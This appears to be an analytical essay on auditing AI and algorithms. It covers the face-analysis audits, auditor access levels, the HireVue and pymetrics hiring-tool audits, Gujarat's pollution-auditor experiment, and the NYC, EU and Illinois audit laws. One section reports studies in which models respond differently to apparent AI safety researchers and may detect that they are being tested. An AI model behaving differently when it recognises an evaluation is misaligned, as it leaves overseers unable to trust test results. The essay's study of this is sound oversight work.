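The three named companies probably did improve more than Amazon and Kairos. IBM improved least of the three, reducing its error rate on darker women by 17.7 percentage points. To have improved as much, Amazon would have had to start with an error rate of 49%, no better than guessing, and Kairos with one of 40%. Both are possible but unlikely.

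It is still unclear whether the audit prompted IBM's new model. IBM executive Ruchir Puri told MIT News in February 2018 that IBM had been working on the model for eight or nine months and that it was not specifically a response to the paper. If so, IBM had started by about June 2017, half a year before it received the paper. Puri also said that IBM had addressed Buolamwini's questions directly, including her set of portraits, so the audit may have affected what IBM tested even if it did not prompt the work.

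The two other companies were also exposed to the publicity. Kairos's chief executive had written about the first audit. ITIF pointed out that Kairos announced an update in October 2018 and Amazon's improvements came in November, both before the follow-up appeared in January 2019. With only five companies, none chosen at random, nobody can separate the effect of being named from everything else happening in the industry.

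The improvements might also be limited to photographs like those in the test. The researchers had not given the portraits to the companies before the second test, but the paper described how to assemble them, so a company could have tuned its product to similar photographs. Testing the products on a new set of faces would have shown whether the improvements extended further.

I still think publicity was a partial substitute for access. Two academics with no inside information published their findings in full and gave companies a reason to compete on a measure none of them had been reporting. The effect on policy went further but is harder to trace. In June 2020, during protests against racism in the United States, IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of its software for at least a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell to police until there was a federal law.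 Campaigners had been citing the audit for two years by then, but the protests explain the timing better.

Publicity did much less to uncover flaws. It works when an outsider can demonstrate a flaw with a few hundred photographs and the public cares about it.

### What outputs cannot show

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort access into levels by what the auditor can see. Some of them work for Apollo Research and so have an interest in auditors getting more access, but their technical argument doesn't depend on that.

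| Level of access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The system's answers to chosen inputs | Run test sets and try by hand to make the system fail |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible answer | Use that information to search for failures |
| White-box | The whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) | Search for failures much more efficiently, study how the model reaches its answers, and retrain it to bring out hidden abilities |
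| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data and internal test results | Trace faults to their source and check how the company made its decisions |

An auditor can have outside-the-box access without white-box access, or the other way round. Deep access can include both.

A black-box auditor, who sees only a system's outputs, can prove that a flaw exists by producing an example but cannot try every input. Casper and colleagues describe a chatbot that might tailor its answers to the user's politics. A black-box auditor can compare the answers it gives to self-described liberals and conservatives, but may not ask about the topics where those answers differ. With white-box access, the auditor can also check whether the model's internal activity differs between the two kinds of user. Finding no such difference is much better evidence that the chatbot does not tailor its answers than finding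 no difference in the outputs alone.

Some flaws do not appear in a system's outputs. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found child-abuse-related content that earlier users had overlooked. If a company trained an image generator on such a dataset and added a filter to block illegal pictures, a black-box auditor would see only harmless pictures and might well pass the product. The abusive material would still be in the training data, and the model might have learned from it. The auditor could not test the model without the filter, because black-box access only allows testing of the complete product.

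Outputs are also a poor guide to fixing a system. The face-analysis audit showed which people the software failed on, but the information about causes and fixes came from Puri, at IBM, who said that the training data had a large influence and that the new model used half a million more balanced images and a different network design. Casper and colleagues add that a company that knows what a black-box test contains can correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault.

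### Models that respond to the tester

The face-analysis products had no information about who had sent the photographs, whereas chatbots and AI agents often receive information about their users. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, gives the model the email address of a logged-in user.

*User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, published by the research group Transluce in August 2026, tested how Claude models respond to information about who the user is. The researchers gave the models the same tasks under 280 invented user profiles, split equally into four groups: well-known people in AI, unknown people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. With the well-known AI people, the models were on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that they would act as they had said they would, and they scored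 other answers 0.11 points lower out of ten. They refused borderline requests from this group about as often as from anyone else.

These averages are small, but some identities produced larger shifts. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, the model was 7.3 percentage points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. The five profiles with the largest overall effects all belonged to AI safety researchers. In a smaller comparison of 24 models from several companies, 22 reported lower confidence to "Askell" than to ordinary users. The models seldom mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning, so an auditor who read that reasoning would usually miss the effect. Zhong and colleagues found no sign that anyone had intended the effect.

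The people most likely to test a model are among those it responds to most unusually. An auditor who logs in with a work address may measure how the model responds to auditors rather than to ordinary users. But invented names can miss behaviour that only a real, recognisable person would trigger. Testers can run the same questions under several identities, as Transluce did, but they have to guess which identities matter.

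Models can also recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, found low rates of deception. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo could not rule out that this was partly because the model had detected the test. Anthropic published this reservation in its report on the model, while describing the model as its "most aligned" yet by its own metrics. That was more forthcoming than Amazon had been in 2019, and it gave readers a reason to discount the good result. Disclosure did not solve the problem, though, and better questions alone may not either if the model can detect that they come from an auditor.

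### Why companies refuse, and what might change their minds

Companies keep auditors out mainly to protect trade secrets, security and privacy. A competitor could learn a great deal from a company's code and training methods. If someone leaked the model, criminals could run it without the company's safeguards. Some companies also argue that deeper access is unnecessary. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Amazon explained that Rekognition ran on many of its own machines, so nobody could download it and test it elsewhere.

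Privacy is a particular difficulty with faces because the people whose photographs are used for training may never have agreed to let a company have them, let alone an auditor. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) warn that even well-meant audits of face software can harm the people they are supposed to protect. After the first face-analysis audit, for example, IBM built a more diverse collection of faces from pictures on the photo-sharing site Flickr, whose users had not consented to this use.

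Casper and colleagues propose ways for auditors to examine a system without removing it from the company. Auditors could work in a secure room there, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites, or they could send their analyses to the company's computers and get back only the results. The company could first give them a mock model and mock data to practise on. Contracts could include penalties for leaks, as they do in financial auditing. These arrangements would also help protect privacy, since auditors would not need to copy anyone's photograph.

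I find the security objection weaker than it seems, because companies already trust many employees with this material, and competitors regularly hire those employees. But the remote method has an unsolved problem. Some results that look harmless could let an auditor reconstruct parts of the model, so somebody would have to rule on disputed requests. If the company does, it regains much of the control that the audit was meant to take away.

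Auditors who have no agreement with the company face a different obstacle, the law. Raji and Buolamwini note that testers can break a company's terms of service, or the US anti-hacking law, by using a product in ways the company does not advertise. The face-analysis auditors largely avoided this by acting like ordinary software developers, the intended customers. That approach would not work for every product, since an outsider testing how Instagram removes accounts, for instance, might need hundreds of fake ones.

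One remedy is a "safe harbour", a promise in law or in a company's terms not to sue, prosecute or ban people who test in good faith. Twitter's bounty gave outsiders such permission for about a week. A permanent version would have to define good faith, and the first face-analysis audit offers a reasonable model. The researchers used public photographs, warned the companies seven weeks ahead and left them unnamed in the early draft. A safe harbour would make black-box testing less risky, but to see a company's training data, an auditor would still need the company's agreement or a law that compels access.

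## Auditors the company pays: two hiring tools and a field experiment in India

An auditor can get a company's consent by working for it. A contracted auditor takes a fee, signs a confidentiality agreement and may see code and data that the face-analysis researchers never saw. In return, the company usually has a say in who does the audit, what it covers and how the public hears about it. HireVue and pymetrics, two American makers of hiring software, each hired outside auditors in 2020 and got a favourable result, but the terms differed so much that one result is more credible than the other. Neither case can show whether the client's money influenced the auditors. A randomised experiment with pollution auditors in India comes much closer to showing this, because the researchers sent someone back to the factories to measure the pollution again.

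### HireVue's audit and HireVue's announcement

HireVue's software scores job applicants on recorded video interviews and short games. In early 2021 the company had more than 700 corporate customers. According to Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021), only about 20% of them used the automatic scoring, and the rest had people review the videos. Some of the models also used applicants' facial movements. The privacy group EPIC (2021) had complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that the tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias.

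In April and May 2020, ORCAA, a consultancy led by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, audited one use of this software, in ready-made tests for people at the start of their careers. The tests scored applicants in eight areas, such as communication and adaptability. The highest-ranked applicants went on to an interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewer looked at everyone in between.

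ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) explains that the audit consisted largely of interviews. The auditors asked HireVue's staff, one of its customers, an AI fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical applicants how the software could fail and how those failures would affect them. They put the answers in a grid, discussed with HireVue which concerns were most serious, and drew up steps to address them. They also read HireVue's documents on how it built and tested its models. VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* pointed out that their report contains no analysis of the code or training data. HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, said in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) that the company had not limited the auditors' access, and that ORCAA had chosen to focus on the people affected.

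HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for a person to score because they contained too little information for it to score, and the audit found that this rate differed between ethnic groups. Minority applicants more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue began scoring short answers automatically, which removed the difference. ORCAA did not report how these applicants scored afterwards, so it is unclear whether the change helped them.

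ORCAA's main conclusion was that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". To assess discrimination, ORCAA relied mainly on the four-fifths rule, a US guideline that every group's pass rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. For example, if 50% of men pass, at least 40% of women should. HireVue was already running this test before the audit.

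ORCAA acknowledged in the report that the audit was not comprehensive and that the use it had examined was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. It also relied on HireVue's account of which repairs the company had made. Of the 20 steps in the report, six dated from before the audit and HireVue had finished four since. The other ten were still in progress or only planned.

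On 12 January 2021, HireVue (2021) published a press release quoting ORCAA's conclusion. ORCAA had written "The assessments", meaning the ready-made tests, but the press release changed this to "[HireVue] assessments", which sounds like all of HireVue's assessments. It also called the audited use "representative", a claim ORCAA had expressly declined to make. The release did mention that the audit concerned early-career applicants, and HireVue later cited that mention in its defence.

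To compare the press release with the report, readers had to download the report from HireVue's website and accept a legal agreement not to share it. Engler (2021), in *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable*, accused HireVue of misrepresenting the audit but, because of this agreement, could not quote the passages that would prove it. Engler also objected that ORCAA had not examined the products that had attracted the criticism, such as custom tests that predict applicants' job performance. ORCAA had recorded people's unease about facial analysis but published no measurement of how that analysis affected scores.

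HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, told VentureBeat that the company had not mischaracterised anything. Other auditors were unhappy too. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of a company that monitors AI systems, told The Markup that using the report as marketing material undermined "the legitimacy of the whole field". O'Neil, ORCAA's founder, told The Markup that she could not comment on the audit. ORCAA's chief strategist, Jacob Appel, told VentureBeat only that any complaints about the release reflected a lack of legal standards.

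The two sides also disagree about who kept the audit narrow. Engler believed that ORCAA had proposed a broader one, while Zuloaga said that HireVue was open to any type of audit and ORCAA had asked to look at a single use. The published report doesn't settle this, because ORCAA wrote only that it had encouraged HireVue to pick a "challenging" case.

Nothing in the record suggests that ORCAA hid a flaw to please its client. Critics could identify the audit's weaknesses because ORCAA had written most of them down. The misleading impression came from HireVue, which controlled both the announcement and the full report that could have corrected it. By 2022, when the original headlines were more than a year old, the report was available on HireVue's website, according to HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022).

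### Pymetrics opens its code

Pymetrics asks applicants to play twelve short games and compares how they play with how an employer's best staff play. The company typically trains a model on 50 to 100 of those employees. Before releasing the model, it tests it on more than 10,000 earlier players who have stated their gender and ethnicity, and it promises not to release a model that breaks the four-fifths rule.

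In the summer of 2020, four computer scientists from Northeastern University checked the company's software against this promise. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), call this a "cooperative audit", in which outsiders do the work but the company gives them more access than they would normally get. The auditors received the source code, internal manuals and the working files from seven finished projects, one of them with all its data. They did not tell pymetrics which tests they would run.

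| Question | What the auditors did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule as pymetrics describes? | Read the code | Yes, for two genders and five ethnic groups |
| Do the models use gender or ethnicity to score people? | Checked what data the models received | No |
| Could a client get a biased model past the check? | Supplied manipulated data about the client's employees | They could not produce a biased model that the check missed |
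| Could a pymetrics employee release a biased model? | Examined the release procedure | The software would not prevent it, but a checklist of over 100 questions and a second reviewer gave reasonable protection |
| Could the handling of missing data hide bias? | Repeated the check with other ways of filling the gaps | The choice made no substantial difference |

Access to the system let the auditors check how pymetrics handles missing data, which they could not have done by only playing the games and reading the scores. When a player skips part of a game, pymetrics fills the gap with the median value for all players. The auditors found that some ethnic groups had more gaps than others and that groups often played differently, so the median could misrepresent some groups. But the model still passed the four-fifths test when the auditors filled the gaps using more accurate methods.

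Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed, but they and the company had agreed beforehand that the audit would not cover the choice of the four-fifths rule or combined groups such as Black women. Pymetrics had been interested in combined groups, but US regulators did not recognise them, and a company might face a legal dispute if it chose a less accurate model to meet a standard the law did not require.

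Checking gender and ethnicity separately can miss disparities between combined groups. Suppose equal numbers of white men, white women, Black men and Black women apply, and their pass rates are 60%, 50%, 50% and 40%. Men then pass 55% of the time and women 45%, a ratio of 0.82. White applicants also pass 55% of the time and Black applicants 45%. The software satisfies the rule on both gender and ethnicity, yet Black women pass only two-thirds as often as white men. The 2018 face-analysis audit found its highest error rates in a combined group of this kind.

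The auditors also did not examine whether the games identify good employees, which they considered outside their expertise as computer scientists. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI with the same title as the survey of auditors, objected to this omission. The objection is serious because software that chose applicants at random would normally satisfy the four-fifths rule too. Wilson and colleagues had seen a confidential presentation on how well the games worked, and urged pymetrics to publish the results.

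Pymetrics paid for the audit through a research grant to the university, in full, before it saw the findings. The contract allowed the auditors to publish unfavourable results after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix the problem in private. The company could comment on drafts, but the auditors had the final say. Only the code, data and internal manuals were confidential. The auditors had considered working unpaid, but worried that this would set a standard that only people with another income could meet, and that it would exploit the graduate students on the team.

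Wilson, in *Algorithm Audits*, published the contract, the budget and a lightly redacted version of the final report. These documents help answer another possible objection, that four of the academic paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics. The paper states that they did not alter the audit's methods or results. Sceptics can also read the original report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* (Wilson, Mislove and colleagues), which the university researchers wrote alone.

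The pymetrics audit is more credible than HireVue's, though it addressed a narrower question. Its auditors tested the software themselves, and the terms of their work are public. But they assumed the company had given them the code it actually used, and their main check on this was a live demonstration.

Both companies also volunteered to be audited, which makes them a poor guide to companies with something to hide. O'Neil told The Markup that she lost auditing jobs most often because of a warning from the client's lawyers. They worried that if an audit found a problem the company could not fix, the company could no longer say it hadn't known.

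### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have a yearly audit. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator. An auditor may not serve the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can withdraw the licence of any auditor who files a false report.

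*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that everyone involved agreed the audits were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost around 40,000 for a typical textile plant. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The researchers and the regulator tested a different system in an experiment with 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half at random for the new system, which ran through 2009 and 2010, and left the others as they were. Factories in the new system had to accept an auditor whom the researchers picked at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the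 second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these re-checks, and ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also re-checked factories in the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' honesty under both systems. The last row of the table is a rough calculation from their figures, which assumes that auditors never reported a violation that didn't exist.

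| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Chance that a reading the auditor passed was really over the limit | 34% | 8% |

The new system reduced false passes by about 80%, from 29 to roughly five in every 100 readings. Auditors found and reported only about 35% of violations under the old system, compared with about 86% under the new one. The low fees suggest that payment by the client made auditors less likely both to discover violations and to disclose them, since an auditor who has already decided what to report has no reason to spend money on finding out the truth.

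False readings in the old system tended to fall just under the limit. For soot and other particles, 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. Auditors in the new system still put 39% of their readings in that range, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when working in the new system, so the improvement did not depend on attracting more honest auditors.

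About six months after the last audits, factories in the new system also polluted less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reduction was almost entirely in water pollution and came mainly from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the old system account for part of the average difference, and capping their readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

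Duflo and colleagues think the dirtiest factories reacted most because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them, which gave their owners reason to fear honest reports. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one in ten of the factories in the study.

Since the changes came as a package, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Pay for accuracy may have mattered, because the pollution levels that auditors reported jumped when it began, and only in the new system. But this is a comparison between years, not between randomly assigned groups. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depended on each other. A factory could bribe a randomly assigned auditor if there were no re-checks, and auditors would still profit from a reputation for leniency if they were not randomly assigned.

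### Choosing the auditor and paying the auditor

The field experiment in Gujarat changed both who chose the auditor and who paid. *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits* separates the two in a recent laboratory experiment about the audits that big companies commission to find out how their suppliers treat workers and communities. Participants played auditors, who saw imperfect evidence about a supplier and then had to report on it. The researchers varied whether the supplier chose the auditor, paid the auditor, or both.

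Auditors whom the supplier had both chosen and paid were more lenient, especially when the evidence looked bad, but payment alone did not make auditors more lenient. The lenient auditors were no more likely than others to believe that the supplier was behaving well, so they seem to have been returning a favour rather than deceiving themselves.

This suggests that companies could keep paying for audits if someone else chose the auditor. But it is only one experiment, and a laboratory session can't reproduce years of business with the same client. A real auditor who depends on a company for next year's income may have reasons other than gratitude to be lenient.

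The result also casts some doubt on the safeguards in the pymetrics audit. Because pymetrics paid in advance, it could not withhold the money if it disliked the findings. But it had agreed to let these particular researchers in, and an auditor may feel grateful for that. The right to publish and the open contract are better protection, because they let other people look for signs of leniency.

### From factories to software

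Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries. One obstacle to applying them to AI is measurement. In Gujarat, the auditors and the colleges tested for the same pollutants in the same places by the same methods, and the law set a limit. Some AI audits can be checked in a similar way. A second team that ran the four-fifths test on the same model and data should get the same ratio, and a regulator could pay auditors according to how closely they matched it. ORCAA's interviews could not be graded this way, because another competent team would have talked to different people and reported different concerns, without either list being false.

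Leniency is also harder to detect in an AI audit, because a lenient auditor can leave out an awkward question and report truthfully on the rest, whereas a lenient pollution auditor writes down a false number. Engler similarly argues that an audit involves countless subjective choices that can easily favour the client. A re-check with the same instructions would leave out the same question. Letting the second auditor choose what to test, as Twitter did with its bounty, would be more useful.

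The colleges in Gujarat had to re-check factories quickly because pollution changes from day to day. An AI re-check could take place months later, provided that the company had been required to keep an exact copy of the model the auditor examined.

A shortage of auditors would be a more practical difficulty. In its first year, the Gujarat study had 42 audit firms, all licensed to do the same standard job. Rumman Chowdhury of Twitter, who had also founded an auditing company, told The Markup in 2021 that only 10 to 20 reputable firms reviewed algorithms. These firms also did very different kinds of work, so a company assigned an auditor at random might get either interviews or an analysis of its code.

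The biggest difference is that the law required Gujarat's factories to have an audit, while HireVue and pymetrics could have chosen not to have one. Around 30% of the factories in the study failed to file an audit report each year, but the reports went to a regulator that could shut factories down. Assigning auditors by lottery does little if a company can decline to take part once it sees which auditor it has drawn.

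The Gujarat finding that probably applies best to AI auditing is that firms working in both systems reported differently in each, even though they had the same staff, skills and equipment. An AI auditor's good reputation is therefore weak evidence of what it will do for a client who can take the work elsewhere. But better incentives for ORCAA would not have solved the problem with HireVue's press release, because the public had to get ORCAA's findings from HireVue, whereas Gujarat's auditors reported to the regulator as well as to the factory.

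### Remedies, and what a client's consent is worth

Many proposals for AI auditing try to reduce the conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that companies cannot shop around for a favourable auditor. They propose a body to inspect the auditors, like the one that oversees company auditors in the United States, and call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. Deborah Raji has proposed a national board to certify auditors and set standards, according to Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal*.

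Gujarat's experience gives reasons to doubt the milder remedies. Everyone there knew who was paying the auditors, and the audits were still unreliable. The state already licensed auditors, limited how many years they could work for the same client, and had a penalty for false reports. But nobody regularly repeated the measurements, so an auditor who invented them ran little risk. A board for AI auditors would probably achieve little unless it redid some of their work.

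Appel suggested to VentureBeat that the law should make companies disclose audit reports, just as it makes listed companies publish their accounts. This would address what went wrong at HireVue more directly than changing who pays for audits, since journalists could have compared the press release with ORCAA's caveats on the day it came out. But it might also discourage companies from commissioning audits, unless the law required them to.

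Stein, Gandhi and colleagues go further in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024) and would take some audits away from private firms. They compared audits in nine settings, including aviation and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. They argue that auditors selected by the company have a reason to be lenient, because they want to be selected again. If a public body selects them, the same wish gives them a reason to do good work. But public bodies are slow to hire and adapt. Stein and colleagues would therefore have governments carry out the most sensitive tests of advanced AI models, and leave black-box tests and audits of governance and security to private firms under public supervision. Their comparison describes how industries arrange audits, but it did not measure which arrangements find more faults.

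The main argument for letting companies choose and pay their auditors is that it gives auditors access. Wilson and colleagues present the cooperative audit as a compromise in which experts see the code and the company need not fear for its trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues report that frontier AI developers usually share non-public information with outsiders under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can then influence the timing and scope of the audit and what the auditors publish. If developers lost that influence while audits remained voluntary, they might agree to fewer audits and show auditors less.

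This argument supports contracts more strongly than it supports payment by the company. Before pymetrics showed Wilson its code, it required a promise not to work for a competitor, and the contract kept the code confidential. Both conditions would have worked just as well if a foundation or an industry fund had paid. A fee also doesn't guarantee access, and many contracted auditors in Costanza-Chock and colleagues' survey said they lacked it.

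A voluntary audit needs the company's consent, however, and a company that can refuse any auditor can keep refusing until it finds one it likes. If the laboratory result holds up, letting the company choose its auditor does more harm than letting it pay the fee. The choice is also harder to take away, because a fund could take over the payments, but only a law can make a company accept an auditor it does not want. A law that merely requires an audit doesn't do that. HireVue (2023) announced that it had hired a consulting firm to audit its algorithms in preparation for New York City's law on hiring software, and it had again picked the firm itself.

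## Independent audits required by law: New York City, the European Union and Illinois

New York City, the European Union and Illinois each require some companies that use or build AI to get independent audits. New York City's law covers software that helps employers choose staff, the EU's covers the largest online platforms, and Illinois's covers developers of frontier AI. The laws differ in what the auditor may see, what the company must publish and what happens after a bad result.

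| | New York City, Local Law 144 | EU, Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts as independent? | Someone with no job at, or financial interest in, the employer or the software vendor, and no part in making or using the tool | An organisation with no conflict of interest, which has sold the platform no related services in the past 12 months | A third party with no financial interest in the developer, and the reverse |
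| What may the auditor see? | The law gives no right of access | All relevant data and premises | All materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules |
| What must the company publish? | A summary of the results | The audit report and the company's response, with redactions | A summary and a redacted report |
| Must the company act on findings? | No | It must carry out the recommendations or explain why not | No, but breaking its own safety plan can bring a fine |
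| Who enforces the law? | A city agency, with fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day | The European Commission, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover | The state attorney general, with fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |

### Who picks the auditor

Under all three laws, the company can choose and pay its own auditor. By Costanza-Chock and colleagues' definitions, these are contracted audits. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024), a study of EU law, defines contracted audits the same way and counts the "big four" accounting firms as contracted auditors. The laws themselves use "independent" to mean roughly that the auditor has no financial tie to the company apart from the fee.

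Of the three, New York City gives companies the most discretion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, says in its guide *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that the city keeps no list of approved auditors and that a software vendor may commission the audit of its own product. The EU bars an auditor from selling the platform related services for 12 months before or after the audit, and from auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Both the EU and Illinois forbid audit fees that depend on the result.

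Gujarat's old system had a stricter limit of three years, but its audits were still unreliable. Gujarat's reform assigned auditors at random and routinely had someone repeat part of their work, and none of the three laws requires either.

### New York's calculation

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began to enforce it on 5 July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), the city was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer may not use an automated tool to assess candidates for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has audited the tool within the past year. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

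The core of the audit is a short calculation. The auditor first works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool selected. Dividing that rate by the rate of the most-selected group gives the group's impact ratio. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, use this example:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
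|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 = 1.00 |
| Women | 100 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80 |

The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combined groups such as Black women, which the pymetrics audit had left out. The auditor may skip any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

The ratio for women in the example just meets the four-fifths rule, the US guideline that HireVue and pymetrics also used. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool had a ratio of 0.3 could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might violate other discrimination laws.

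Many tools give applicants a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. This can hide a large gap if the employer selects only applicants who score well above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a test, and 50 of each score above the median. The published audit would show an impact ratio of 1.00, meaning that the two groups did equally well. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 people, and 15 of them are men, women get interviews a third as often as men.

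The auditor usually works from a record of past applicants and how the tool treated them. This has one advantage over the black-box tests of face-analysis software, because it shows what happened to real people, but it does not show why. Most employers lease their tools from vendors, and Wright and colleagues point out that employers and their auditors usually cannot see the vendor's training data or how the software works. The city put the duty on employers because it has no power over vendors based elsewhere.

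If the record is too small for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data, such as invented applicants. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules don't specify how to judge significance or how to make the test data. The city's guide confirms that the city left both questions open, the second to allow for "flexibility". To run invented applicants through the tool, an auditor would also need at least black-box access, which the law doesn't provide.

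### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University look for the audits that employers had posted. Acting as job seekers, the students spent up to half an hour per employer searching its website and its pages on two job sites. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted a report. The researchers sampled from a pool that included employers already known to have posted one, so the rate among similar employers may be even lower.

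The search does not show that the other 373 employers broke the law. Local Law 144 covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore lease the same software and have different duties, depending on how much weight their recruiters give the score. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of the tool, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision.

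Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the law required one. The employer might not use such a tool, might not know about the law, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have put the report where the students didn't find it. When Consumer Reports emailed the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it used hiring algorithms elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs.

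Some employers seem to have had an audit and kept it private. In a companion study, several audit firms told interviewers that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the results. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that posted a report with impact ratios below 0.8 for two groups and later removed it, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

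The penalties help explain why an employer might do this. The largest fine for a single continuing violation is $547,500 a year. A discrimination case can cost much more, and a published ratio below 0.8 would be useful evidence for the plaintiff, so a lawyer might reasonably advise a client to risk the fine.

The published results fit this explanation. Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports, only nine were below 0.8. Yet the auditors interviewed for the companion study thought that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market would break the four-fifths rule. These were only impressions, and Wright and colleagues could not prove that employers were withholding bad results. If they were, employers were least likely to disclose the findings that applicants most needed to see, even though the law's purpose was disclosure.

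To avoid employers that posted no audit, job seekers would need to know which employers use a tool and be able to find the report when there is one. Students looking for an audit report often gave up after clicking through an average of 19 pages. Only 31% of the documents they thought might be audit reports were.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find, and by November 2024 they had 116 audits in 44 reports. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination, but the team published its data and code. The team found audits for about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. An industry report had estimated that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes some automation.

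In their collection, 53% of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues' figure of nine in 386 is the share of individual ratios below 0.8, not the share of audits. The 13 distinct reports in that earlier study had about 30 ratios each. If every ratio had a 2.3% chance of being low, independently of the others, about half of all reports would contain a low one. The same results can therefore give readers opposite impressions of whether a tool "passed." All the low ratios in the later study involved race or a combination of race and sex, and none came from comparing men and women alone.

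A bigger problem is that many applicants don't state their race or sex. Auditors leave these applicants out of the calculation because the law forbids guessing their race or sex. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given this information, and in several audits they far outnumbered those who had.

Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and another *x* applicants gave no answer, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere between

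s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

Both figures assume that all the missing applicants belong to the group. The lower one assumes that the tool rejected them all, and the upper one that it selected them all. In the earlier example, 40 of 100 women were selected. If 20 more applicants had not stated their sex, the women's rate could be anywhere from 40/120 to 60/120. With the men's rate still at 0.50, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.00.

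Applying this to the published audits, the researchers found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8, the threshold that lawyers care about. That is a worst case, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, the share fell to 28%.

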